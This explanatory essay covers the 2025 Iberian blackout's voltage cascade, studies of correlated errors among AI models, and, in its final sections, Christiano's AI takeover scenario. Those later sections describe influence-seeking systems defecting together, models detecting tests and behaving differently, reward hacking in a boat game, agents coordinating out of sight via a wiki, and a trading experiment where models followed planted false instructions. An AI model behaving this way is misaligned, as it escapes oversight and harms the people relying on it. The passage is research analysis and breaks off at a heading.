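In an alternating-current grid, some energy flows back and forth without doing useful work. It builds the electric and magnetic fields around lines, transformers and motors, and returns when those fields shrink. Engineers call this flow reactive power and measure it in megavars (Mvar). Active power, measured in megawatts (MW), does the useful work. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage around it, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage.

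A transmission line both supplies and absorbs reactive power. Its electric field supplies a fairly constant amount, while its magnetic field absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current. Suppose a 400 kV line supplies 60 Mvar, and absorbs 60 Mvar when it carries 500 MW. If the flow falls to 250 MW, the line absorbs only 15 Mvar, and the surplus of 45 Mvar raises the voltage.

When lines are lightly loaded, power plants have to absorb some of this surplus. If a plant trips, it stops absorbing it, and the lines that carried its output become even more lightly loaded. Both effects raise the voltage at neighbouring plants, and those close to their overvoltage threshold may trip next.

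Most renewable plants in Spain ran at a fixed power factor, which keeps reactive power in a constant ratio to active power. For a plant that produces P megawatts and absorbs Q megavars, the power factor f is P/√(P² + Q²), so

Q = P × √(1 − f²)/f

At a fixed power factor of 0.98, a plant producing 500 MW absorbs about 102 Mvar of reactive power. If its output drops to 300 MW, it absorbs only 61 Mvar, even if the voltage is already too high. A plant in voltage control mode would absorb more as the voltage rose, so its gain is negative.

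### Two oscillations after noon

Voltage on the Spanish grid had varied more than usual since about 9 a.m., according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, but had stayed mostly within limits. Spain was exporting about 5,000 MW. From 12:03 to 12:08, power on the peninsula swung back and forth about every 1.6 seconds, which the panel traced to power electronics in one area of southern Spain. A slower, five-second swing followed from 12:19 to 12:22. This was a well-known type of swing, in which distant parts of the European grid move against each other.

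Spanish and French operators calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines inside Spain. But these steps left less power flowing on each line, so the lines absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose. The *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026), by Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, concludes that the measures helped cause the collapse and recommends that operators take voltage into account before using them again.

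The swings had also lowered the voltage at times, so operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. Each reactor stayed disconnected until staff decided to reconnect it and did so manually. At 12:32, when the swings had died down and the voltage was below 420 kV, only about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was in use.

### From 12:32:00 to 12:33:29

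Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Because they ran at a fixed power factor, they also absorbed less reactive power. Another 208 MW of smaller wind and solar plants reduced output or disconnected for unknown reasons. Local networks drew about 317 MW more from the transmission grid, partly because rooftop solar systems had tripped.

| Time | Event |
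|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of wind and solar trips near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar trips near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 928 MW of wind and solar trips in Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips |
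| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete |

The Granada plants were lost when overvoltage protection tripped a transformer connecting them to the grid. The next group of plants lost was about twice as large, and the third was about 1.3 times as large as the second. A gain above 1 would produce this pattern. The ratios do not measure the gain, though, because plants that reduced their output without tripping had also raised the voltage, and the reactive power lost in each step mattered more than the megawatts.

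By 12:33:18 Spain had lost just over 2,500 MW of generation in little more than a minute. Europe's grid is built to survive a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, so the shortage of power alone does not explain the collapse. According to the panel, the disconnections quickly weakened the forces that hold generators in step with one another. The panel also simulated a grid with more inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning generators to changes in speed, and Spain and Portugal still fell out of step with the rest of Europe. A larger reserve of equipment able to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

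Conventional power stations can also control voltage, so the result for inertia does not show whether having more of them would have helped. But several of those running that day controlled voltage poorly. Spanish rules required them to match a target for reactive power at least 75 percent of the time, and some did not. The rules did not specify how fast they had to respond, and a plant that missed its target paid no penalty.

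### Load shedding against high voltage

Automatic load shedding operated as designed in both countries but could not stop the collapse. Its designers had mainly planned for low frequency, which disconnecting customers corrects. But disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines and removes equipment that absorbs reactive power, both of which tend to raise voltage. Load shedding can therefore counteract a fall in frequency while amplifying a rise in voltage. In Ohio in 2003, where voltage was low, cutting load would have helped with both frequency and voltage.

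Load shedding can also disconnect customers' rooftop solar. Suppose a district uses 100 MW and its rooftops produce 40 MW. Disconnecting it relieves the grid of only 60 MW. If the rooftops produce 120 MW, disconnecting it makes the shortage 20 MW worse. The panel recommended that load shedding skip districts that are sending power to the grid, and that emergency plans also cover rapid changes in voltage.

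### A margin of 5 kilovolts or none

European rules normally keep a 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV. A 1998 Spanish procedure allowed up to 435 kV, but plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they had started operating. Some plants were therefore allowed to disconnect as soon as the voltage exceeded the grid's upper limit, and the others once it was 5 kV above that limit. With an upper limit of 420 kV, as in Portugal, the margin would have been 15 to 20 kV.

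The voltage in Spain was more than 10 percent above its nominal level for only 16 seconds. *Informe final sobre el apagón* (gruizlegal, 2026) quotes the panel's explanation that Europe's scale for grid incidents counts high voltage only after 30 seconds. Spain therefore had no voltage violation on that scale before it blacked out.

Some plants tripped earlier than the rules allowed. Their thresholds were too low, or they had no delay to let a brief peak pass. Some measured the voltage at a point away from their connection to the grid, where it could differ. Digital Substation reports that at least ten trips violated the requirements.

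Rooftop solar systems also tripped, and more of them did so as the voltage on the transmission grid rose, according to combined customer data that two inverter manufacturers voluntarily gave the panel. Operators could not see the output of these systems or control them. The data cover only two manufacturers' systems, so they do not show how much rooftop generation Spain lost in total.

### How alike the plants were

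The plants' limits and delays varied, sometimes in breach of the rules, whereas the German solar plants had all shared a threshold of 50.2 Hz. This variety did not protect the grid, because every trip pushed the voltage in the same direction. As in the German simulation of plants with sensitive frequency settings, the first plants to trip can cause plants that follow the rules to trip too, in this case by pushing the voltage to their limits.

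The fixed power factor was a shared rule, closer to true uniformity, and it made most renewable plants respond to a fall in their output in the same unhelpful way. Differences in trip settings could not make up for this, because the grid needed plants that would absorb more reactive power as the voltage rose. For example, if trips and falling output contribute a gain of 1.2, the voltage rise feeds itself. Adding enough plants in voltage control mode to contribute −0.5 would reduce the total to 0.7, and a shock would stop growing at about 3.3 times its original size.

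### The dispute over responsibility

The panel said there was no single cause and left questions of liability to national authorities. Euronews (2026) quotes ENTSO-E's president, Damian Cortinas, calling the blackout "a perfect storm of multiple factors". PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) reports that he also said the problem was voltage control, not renewables. Operators from Austria and Hungary led the panel, and its members came from grid operators and regulators, including Spain's operator, Red Eléctrica, and the CNMC, but not from generating companies. The findings do not obviously favour Red Eléctrica, since the panel criticised the manual switching of reactors as well as the behaviour of power plants.

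The Spanish government had also found several causes in its June 2025 report. According to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*, the government described a chain of overvoltage disconnections, blamed miscalculations by Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia, and ruled out a cyberattack. Red Eléctrica (2025) put more emphasis on the plants, calling for a review of overvoltage settings to prevent further "incorrect disconnections" and for generators to meet their voltage control obligations.

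According to a statement in the records of an inquiry in Spain's lower house, the Congreso de los Diputados, Iberdrola and other companies had told Red Eléctrica about oscillations and abnormal voltages in the days before the blackout and on the morning it happened. In another session, a speaker showed figures in which disconnections of plants and customers rose 4.5-fold between 2021 and 2023, and pointed to overvoltage trips on 22 April 2025, six days before the blackout. If the figures are right, Red Eléctrica had reason to keep more reactive power in reserve, and owners whose plants had tripped had reason to check their settings.

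The fixed power factor is harder to blame on either side. A 2014 royal decree imposed it on renewable plants and made voltage control voluntary for them. Red Eléctrica proposed new voltage control rules in July 2021, but the CNMC did not approve a revision until June 2025, after the blackout. The CNMC says it first had to run trials and fit the service to European market law. It is now investigating companies that operated under the old rules.

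On 17 April 2026 the regulator, CNMC, opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and 19 other proceedings over power plants, according to Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026). The plants' owners include Endesa, Iberdrola, Naturgy and Repsol. CNMC (2026) said a week later that it had found signs of long-lasting breaches, some on dates other than the day of the blackout, but that it was not attributing the blackout to these companies by opening the cases.

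The number of cases later reached 56, including three for alleged very serious offences. Diari Catalunya's *Nuclear Power Plants Under Scrutiny After Blackout and CNMC Investigations* reports that one of the three concerns Red Eléctrica and the other two concern operators of nuclear plants. The industry group Foro Nuclear replied that the nuclear cases were unrelated to the blackout.

The regulator expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (Qué!, 2026). *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (Qué!, 2026) reports that the first proposed fines, in December 2026, are for minor infringements, which carry a maximum of €600,000.

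Missing data make it difficult to assign responsibility more precisely. Several owners told the panel that they had no fault records to explain why their plants had tripped. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's warning that not all records had accurately synchronised clocks and that its list of events might omit some trips. When hundreds of megawatts disconnect within a second or two, a small clock error can reverse the apparent order of two trips and make an effect look like a cause.

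### Changes since the blackout

Spain made several changes before the panel finished its work. The June 2025 rules let renewable plants follow voltage targets that Red Eléctrica sends in real time. Plants that choose not to must still keep a fixed power factor. In July 2025 the government approved more equipment for the transmission grid, including reactors and synchronous compensators, which are spinning machines that supply or absorb reactive power without generating electricity.

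Rapid voltage changes continued after the blackout. In September 2025 Red Eléctrica told the CNMC that the voltage was within limits but was changing fast enough to risk disconnecting many plants or customers at once. Solar and wind plants could change their output within seconds, and fifteen-minute trading gave them more occasions to do so. In October the regulator temporarily required more plants to change output gradually, and in January 2026 it extended the measures for up to a year. A fixed power factor is less dangerous when output changes gradually, because reactive power then changes gradually too, which gives operators time to compensate.

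Red Eléctrica has also relied heavily on gas-fired plants to stabilise the grid. Partly for this reason, the regulator, the CNMC, cut the company's performance payment for 2025 by 84 percent, according to Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026). Renewable plants could do more to stabilise the grid. The CNMC counts 614 renewable plants on the transmission grid, with a combined capacity of about 28,000 MW, that are recent enough to follow voltage targets without new investment. In March 2026 it suggested considering whether to require them to do so.

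The panel's recommendations are voluntary. It wants generators to use voltage control mode wherever possible, reactors to switch automatically, and Spain to keep its 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV. It also asks operators to check protection settings after every unexpected trip, even when no customer loses power, and proposes that new technical rules require small solar systems to stay connected during high voltage.

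Restoration also needs work. Several attempts to restart parts of Spain from local power stations failed, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Spain's competition regulator considered the recovery "swift and effective", but found that some of the stations in the restart plans were unavailable and that nobody had ever fully tested the process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). The panel recommends testing such stations realistically every three years.

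## Measurements of correlated behaviour among AI models, 2025 and 2026

Any engineer could read Spain's rule that renewable plants keep a fixed power factor, because it was in a royal decree. Nobody has written down the rules followed by a language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks. Researchers therefore have to compare models by giving them the same questions and checking how similar the answers are. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, although most of this evidence comes from quizzes and simulated markets.

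### Why a better shared program can give worse results

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) explains how a shared program can do harm even when it works as intended. In its model, two firms each want to hire one person. They choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use a program that makes fewer mistakes but gives every user the same ranking.

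Suppose one candidate is worth 10 to either firm and the others are worth nothing. Each firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first half the time, and the program's ranking does so 70 percent of the time. A ranking that doesn't put her first puts her near the bottom, so no firm that uses it will hire her. The table shows a firm's average gain.

| | Rival ranks for itself | Rival uses the program |
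|---|---|---|
| Firm ranks for itself | 3.75 | 3.25 |
| Firm uses the program | 5.25 | 3.50 |

A firm gains by using the program whatever its rival does, but when both use it, each gets 3.50 instead of 3.75. When the firms rank candidates separately, one can hire the candidate the other has missed, so she gets a job 75 percent of the time. That falls to 70 percent with a shared ranking, because both firms miss her together. The harm arises only when the program is slightly better than the firms' own judgement. A program that was right 80 percent of the time would leave both firms better off.

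Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the same thing can happen with many kinds of ranking error. According to elmerdata's blog essay *Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos proved in 2026 that the harm is limited, because the firms' choices always achieve at least half of the best possible total.

### The same wrong answers

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. They used the published answers of 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face.

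| Leaderboard | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Random guessing is a low standard for comparison, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others, and people might choose it too. But some pairs of models agreed far more than others. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 13.5 percentage points more often, while coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. On Hugging Face, a shared company added 6.6 points and a shared basic design added 7.6, compared with 5 points for the same difference in accuracy.

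The questions themselves may explain part of the link with accuracy, because the few that accurate models still get wrong may have an especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs. They then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each picked a model at random, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. Random rankings would have left out 0.3 percent, but competent recruiters working separately would also agree that some applicants were unsuitable.

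### Repeated rejection by one company's hiring software

Real hiring records show a similar pattern, though they involve an older kind of AI. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data from pymetrics, whose software screened 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played short online games, and pymetrics trained models to compare their results with those of each employer's current staff.

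The models rejected 42 percent of applications on average. At that rate, if the decisions were independent, about 3 percent of people who applied for four jobs would be rejected from all four, and about 0.02 percent of people who applied for ten would be rejected from all ten. The actual figures were 10 percent and 4 percent. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each job's own rejection rate and also found significantly more repeated rejection than independent decisions would produce.

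This doesn't prove that sharing a vendor caused the extra rejections. Someone who suits few jobs would get many rejections from independent recruiters too. Pymetrics also reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so even different models were judging the same data.

For comparison, the study used an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies. The companies' decisions looked independent, but the economists had made the applications equally appealing, which removed most of the differences that would lead separate recruiters to agree. Bana herself says in Smith's *Q&A* (2026) that the paper contains no causal evidence.

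Rejected applicants still had chances elsewhere. When pymetrics ran 495 of its models on 939 applicants, every applicant passed at least 52. Hedden and Raghavan, whose argument elmerdata summarises, add that if the number of jobs is fixed, employers' use of the same software changes which people go without a job but not how many.

### Ten copies that forecast like one or two

In a prediction market, people bet on the answer to a question, and the price combines their opinions. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a market with ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The copies bet on which of two answers to a quiz question was true.

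The ten copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which makes the copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than one copy alone (70.2 percent). Markets with 5, 20 or 40 copies did about as well.

Copies of a model can give different answers because the model's output is partly random. Increasing the randomness lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. Increasing it further lowered the correlation to 0.21, but accuracy fell to 62 percent because the copies made more mistakes of their own.

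Much of the correlation came from preference optimisation, a late stage of training that teaches a model to give the kind of answer people prefer. Begin and colleagues compared the Tulu 3 models before and after this stage. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. Preference optimisation also made the larger model much more accurate, so developers have good reason to keep using it.

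The quiz covers common misconceptions, which probably makes shared errors more frequent than in ordinary forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 568 real forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so together they were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of this correlation was unavoidable, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

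Spiro also checked whether these errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release, human forecasts did not move detectably towards the models' errors. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, and the forecasters were unusually skilled.

### Traders that read the same commentary

Ross and colleagues studied trading directly, in three experiments. In the first, they gave seven models 64 descriptions of a market and asked each model what it would trade. The descriptions differed in the gap between the price and the asset's true value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. For each model, they subtracted the part of its trades that the price gap explained, then measured how closely the rest matched between each pair of models.

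Averaging the remainders of even a very large number of models would still leave about half the variance of a single model's, roughly what averaging two independent models would leave. This implies a correlation of about 0.5. The correlation was higher between models that scored better on general tests. These scores, together with whether the two models came from the same company, explained 48 to 58 percent of the differences between pairs, though sharing a company had no significant effect.

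The result on companies is weak evidence because at most three of the 21 pairs among the seven models could share a company. The study lists only two models from each of four companies. Kim and colleagues tested far more models and did find an effect. The remainders also include reasonable responses to trends and analysts' opinions, so part of the correlation may reflect good judgement rather than shared error.

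In the second experiment, copies of one model traded a single asset alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and the models received a slightly inaccurate estimate of it. The more trades the models made, the closer the price stayed to the true value. Their similar behaviour helped because they all pushed the price towards the true value, so their gain was negative in the terms used for the power grid.

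The third experiment added eight pieces of commentary that every agent read in every round. In one version, the commentary was neutral. In the other, all eight pieces contained a false claim that the estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high and an instruction to trade on a lower one. When the true value rose to 120, an agent that followed this commentary would estimate it at about 92 to 96 and, with the price at 100, sell when it should have bought.

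The table covers markets in which one model made all the trades. The second experiment used Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, and the third used a version listed as Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Model | Average pricing error without commentary | Trades in the right direction, neutral commentary | Trades in the right direction, false commentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite or Flash | 1.33 | 100% | 68% |
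| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.69 | 100% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.10 | 100% | 42% |

With false commentary, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as in a market with only random traders. The errors grew as the models made more trades. Sonnet, which had the best general test scores of the three, did worst in both experiments. It traded more cautiously than the others when its information was accurate, and it traded in the wrong direction most often when the commentary was false.

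These figures come from only three runs of each condition, compared with five in the second experiment. The commentary told agents what to do, so the experiment also partly tested whether they would obey instructions in the text they read. A milder rumour might have had less effect. Every agent received the commentary directly, which made it a common trigger. It probably did not start a runaway fall, because agents that believed the lower estimate would stop selling once the price reached it.

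### Less herding than people

A Federal Reserve study, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), seems to point the other way. It used four language models to repeat an experiment that economists had run with 32 financial professionals in London. Participants trade an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each sees the price, everyone's earlier trades, and a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time. Herding means ignoring the signal to follow the majority.

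The models followed their own signals in 61 to 97 percent of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, while the professionals did so in 46 to 51 percent. The models made the same trade regardless of their signal in 0 to 9 percent of decisions, versus about 20 percent for the professionals. When the models did this, they traded against the majority. They sometimes relied on their own signals when other people's trades were better evidence.

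Hansen and Lee's result is compatible with the others because herding is only one cause of similar trades. Their agents had separate signals, while the agents in Ross and colleagues' third experiment all read the same commentary. Suppose eleven agents each follow a signal that is right 70 percent of the time. If the signals are independent, a majority will be wrong at once about 8 percent of the time. If all eleven receive the same signal, they will all be wrong 30 percent of the time, even though none has copied another.

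One of Hansen and Lee's side experiments shows how a shared error could arise, though they note that they did not study model monoculture. When they used red for good news and green for bad, the models made very few rational decisions. Many agents built on those models could misread such a signal at the same moment without seeing one another's trades.

AI agents' behaviour in calm conditions does not show how they would behave in a crisis. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents herd more under stress.

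### Whether mixing models helps

Mixing models reduces correlation, but the benefit varies widely. Begin and colleagues compared four small models from different developers and found an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten forecasters are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones at the first correlation and 2.2 at the second. Giving ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, helped almost as much as mixing models and did not reduce accuracy.

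With a correlation of 0.40, any number of different models would be worth at most 2.5 independent ones. With the correlation of 0.77 that Spiro measured among three larger models, the limit is 1.3. The two studies used different questions and measures of error, so the difference between their results does not prove that combining different models helps less as models improve. However, Kim and colleagues and Ross and colleagues both found more correlation among better models.

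Ross and colleagues describe each agent's error as the sum of a part common to its family of models, a part common to all agents, and a private part. Mixing families helps cancel the first part but leaves the second, which comes from shared information, unchanged. Their market simulations used one model at a time, so they did not test whether a mixed market would have resisted the false commentary better.

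Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) make a similar distinction in *Monoculture Robust Learning* for models trained on the same data. If a mistake depends on chance during training, training several models separately reduces the likelihood that they all make it. But if the data contain no examples from some small group of qualified applicants, every model may reject that group, and only more data will help.

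Language models can also differ in how they trade, which can matter more than differences in their quiz errors. *Machine Spirits* (2026) reports a wide range of behaviour among models in a laboratory market with six traders and fifty rounds. It suggests that earlier experiments may have found calm markets because they used too few kinds of model. Mixing models might therefore add one that chases rising prices as easily as one that resists them.

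In other situations, agents do best by choosing different actions, as when two drivers should take different roads. Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues prove in *The Symmetry Trap* that identical agents that learn in the same way can get stuck in a worse outcome in such games. Slightly different agents get stuck as well, because differences help only above a certain threshold.

### What regulators have done

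The Bank of England warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that AI could lead trading firms to take similar positions and sell together under stress. They might do so because they used the same few models or the same data, or because their own designs had become alike. The Bank said AI could also make forced sales rarer by improving risk management, and make portfolios less alike by allowing more customised investments. At that time, AI models that traded on their own did not appear to be widely used.

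In March 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, asked for further work on AI agents in payments and markets, according to its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). A parliamentary committee had accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected the accusation in April and said it was running simulations, with herding as a focus.

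Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, returned to the subject in a June speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes her warning that agents that respond alike to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress". She also thought it unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does.

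The June 2026 annual report of the Bank for International Settlements calls for supervisors to be able to see when models lead firms to hold similar positions, follow one another or collude, according to elmerdata. Supervisors would need information about groups of firms, because checking one firm's model cannot show how many others use a similar one.

These warnings concern what might happen. The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC's April Warning* reports that the Bank's committee concluded in spring 2026 that firms had not yet adopted AI in ways that posed a risk to the whole system. The experiments on AI traders all used simulated markets, so they cannot show whether correlated models have already moved real prices. The hedge fund losses of 2026 do not show this either, because human stock pickers lost money along with the quantitative funds.

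To trace a fall in prices to correlated models, investigators would have to know which models the sellers used and what information those models had received. Similar trades would not be enough evidence, because people who read the same news can also sell at the same time. Researchers had a similar problem after the flash crash of 2010, when they had data on the trades but not the programs' code.

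## Where these cases fail as analogies for AI agents

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a failure of AI systems that begins much like a blackout. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack makes a few automated systems behave badly. Their failures enlarge the disturbance, so other systems face conditions unlike those in their training and start to fail too. Frightened people then make mistakes of their own. In this scenario, the systems are linked by how unfamiliar the world has become, and the gain is above 1.

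### Systems that seek influence

People can recover from blackouts and crashes partly because the equipment does not oppose repair. Christiano's scenario is worse because some of the systems seek influence, including control over institutions and armed forces.

Training could produce such systems by accident. Developers try many versions of a model and keep those that score well. A system that seeks influence has reason to score well, because people give more responsibility to systems that perform well. Choosing systems that seem harmless may not help, since it also rewards skill at seeming harmless. Christiano helped invent a common training method based on people's ratings of answers. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton regard this method as a temporary fix, because it rewards high scores rather than real help.

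Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seekers. Many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, and far fewer match what its developers intended. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might learn roughly the right goal before it is capable enough to benefit from seeking influence.

As long as people could recover from a joint failure, influence-seeking systems would do best by behaving well. Once people depended too heavily on automation to recover, the systems might gain more from a catastrophe than from cooperation. Many could then stop cooperating at about the same time. They would still be there afterwards, too capable for people to remove. Reducing the dependence beforehand would be expensive, and if people fixed every small failure promptly, they might never see a medium-sized one that convinced them to do it.

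In the scenario, systems can therefore fail together for two reasons: unfamiliar conditions and changed incentives. The cases since 1987 are evidence mainly about unfamiliar conditions. The closest they come to changed incentives is the withdrawal of market makers in 2007 and 2010, when trading became too risky for them.

### Replies and later versions

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected in a comment on the post that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would police one another. The world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, but this is unlikely because they have no strong way to coordinate.

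Wei Dai replied that systems might prefer a catastrophe if they otherwise expected people to take back control, and that they would not need much coordination. In China's warlord era, for example, many military commanders each seized power for themselves. Ngo answered that enough systems would still have to act together while others opposed them. He thought this would be difficult for systems as powerful as companies but fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries.

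Another commenter pointed to an AI system trained on a boat-racing game. It collected power-ups instead of finishing the race, and did not race properly to hide this. The example is less reassuring now that models can recognise when they are being tested.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without any coordinated attempt to gain power. It argues that economies and states have served people's interests because they needed people to take part. A state that raised most of its taxes from AI profits would have less reason to serve its citizens. Companies and governments that kept relying on people would lose to competitors that did not. The loss of control could be effectively irreversible, but it would involve no sudden fall that a trading halt or load shedding could interrupt.

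Christiano has since become more worried. In a lecture in Toronto that November, quoted in Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he said that if development continued as fast as possible, the chance of an AI takeover within three years would be "something like a coin flip". By takeover he meant that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, and people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. In an interview in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent.

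These are personal estimates, and they depend largely on how soon AI becomes much better than people at almost everything. Blackouts and market crashes provide no evidence about that timing. They can help only with the narrower question of how AI agents would respond to a shock compared with relays, inverters and trading programs. Six differences matter most.

### A response nobody can look up

An engineer can read a relay's threshold, calculate whether heavy load would reach it, and change it. A learned model has no such number, so to find out how it responds to a rare situation, developers have to put it in that situation many times and record what it does.

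Suppose 3,000 tests of one situation produce no bad response. The true rate of bad responses could still be 1 in 1,000, because at that rate all 3,000 tests would go well about 5 percent of the time. If a million copies faced that situation at the same time, about a thousand would respond badly at that rate.

Even this calculation depends on the model behaving the same way in tests and in use. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano doubts this, because models can detect a test and change their behaviour. Developers can also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much its Astra model's reasoning could reveal about possible misbehaviour.

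Learned models have an advantage too, because they can use evidence that a fixed rule ignores. In 2003, a model with readings from neighbouring lines might have recognised that the Sammis-Star line was overloaded but had no fault. Learning therefore makes a cascade less likely in situations similar to the training data and more likely in rare ones, where nobody can find and correct a dangerous response beforehand.

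### Agents that expect a reaction

The portfolio insurance formula produced the same order for a fund at a given price however many funds used it, and the trading models of October 1997 did not account for the approaching trading halt. An AI agent, by contrast, can predict both a halt and how other traders will respond to it.

An agent that recognises forced sales might hold off selling, or it might buy, which counteracts the fall in price. But it might instead sell before the others do, as some traders did ahead of the portfolio insurers in 1987. Foresight makes a cascade more likely when the first to act gets a better price, and less likely when agents lose little by waiting. Waiting can also do harm, as in the flash crash, when programs that stopped trading left many shares without buyers.

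Agents might also coordinate. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* reports that agents inside leading AI laboratories have found one another and begun to work together, although their developers intended each to work alone. Fortune describes OpenAI agents that used a public wiki as a message board. Agents that communicate could quickly spread either a correction or a mistake.

AI agents may also predict one another's behavior wrongly. For example, an agent that wrongly expects a rush of orders can start one. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists such mistaken predictions among six ways groups of agents fail.

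### Copies with the same training

Copies of a model will not all act alike, unlike relays with the same threshold, because they are given different instructions and documents and their output is partly random. But the randomness offers less protection than it seems to.

Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI agent decide separately whether to place a large order, and a news report raises each copy's probability of doing so from 5 to 60 percent. About 600 will place one instead of 50, and random variation will typically change that number by only about 15. This randomness makes any one copy hard to predict but barely affects the size of the surge. Reducing the surge requires differences that change the copies' probabilities, such as different information or instructions.

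A tripped power line normally sets off an alarm, but Gradient Institute warns that when many agents make the same mistake, their agreement can look like confirmation that they are right. Using models from several companies helps only partly, because the correlations measured in 2025 and 2026 were often high between models from different companies too.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described an extreme case in an interview with Rodriguez. If one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three best models, he said, about ten minds would decide almost everything. That count leaves out differences in what each copy sees, but the number of separately trained models is still a better guide to how independent the decisions are than the number of copies. A cascade is less likely among copies than among identical relays, but more likely than among the same number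 of people deciding independently.

### Uses with nothing to link them

Many uses of AI have no shared quantity, like a market's price or a grid's frequency, through which one agent's actions affect another. If an agent in one hospital misreads a letter, nothing changes for an agent in another. If both use the same model, a flaw in it could still trigger errors in both, but neither agent's errors would add to the other's. For most current uses, this makes a cascade through feedback much less likely.

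Agents that exchange messages create new links, and the agents on the public wiki had formed links that nobody planned. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company where the agent that registers new employees has to deal with others that grant computer access and set up pay. Suppose each agent that accepts a false statement passes it to five others, and each of those has a 10 percent chance of accepting it. The gain is 0.5, so one error leads to an average of two in total, including the original. If the chance is 30 percent, the gain is 1.5 and the error can spread through most of the network.

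Christiano's scenario requires each failure to make conditions less familiar for other systems across much of the economy. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is.

### Withdrawing a model

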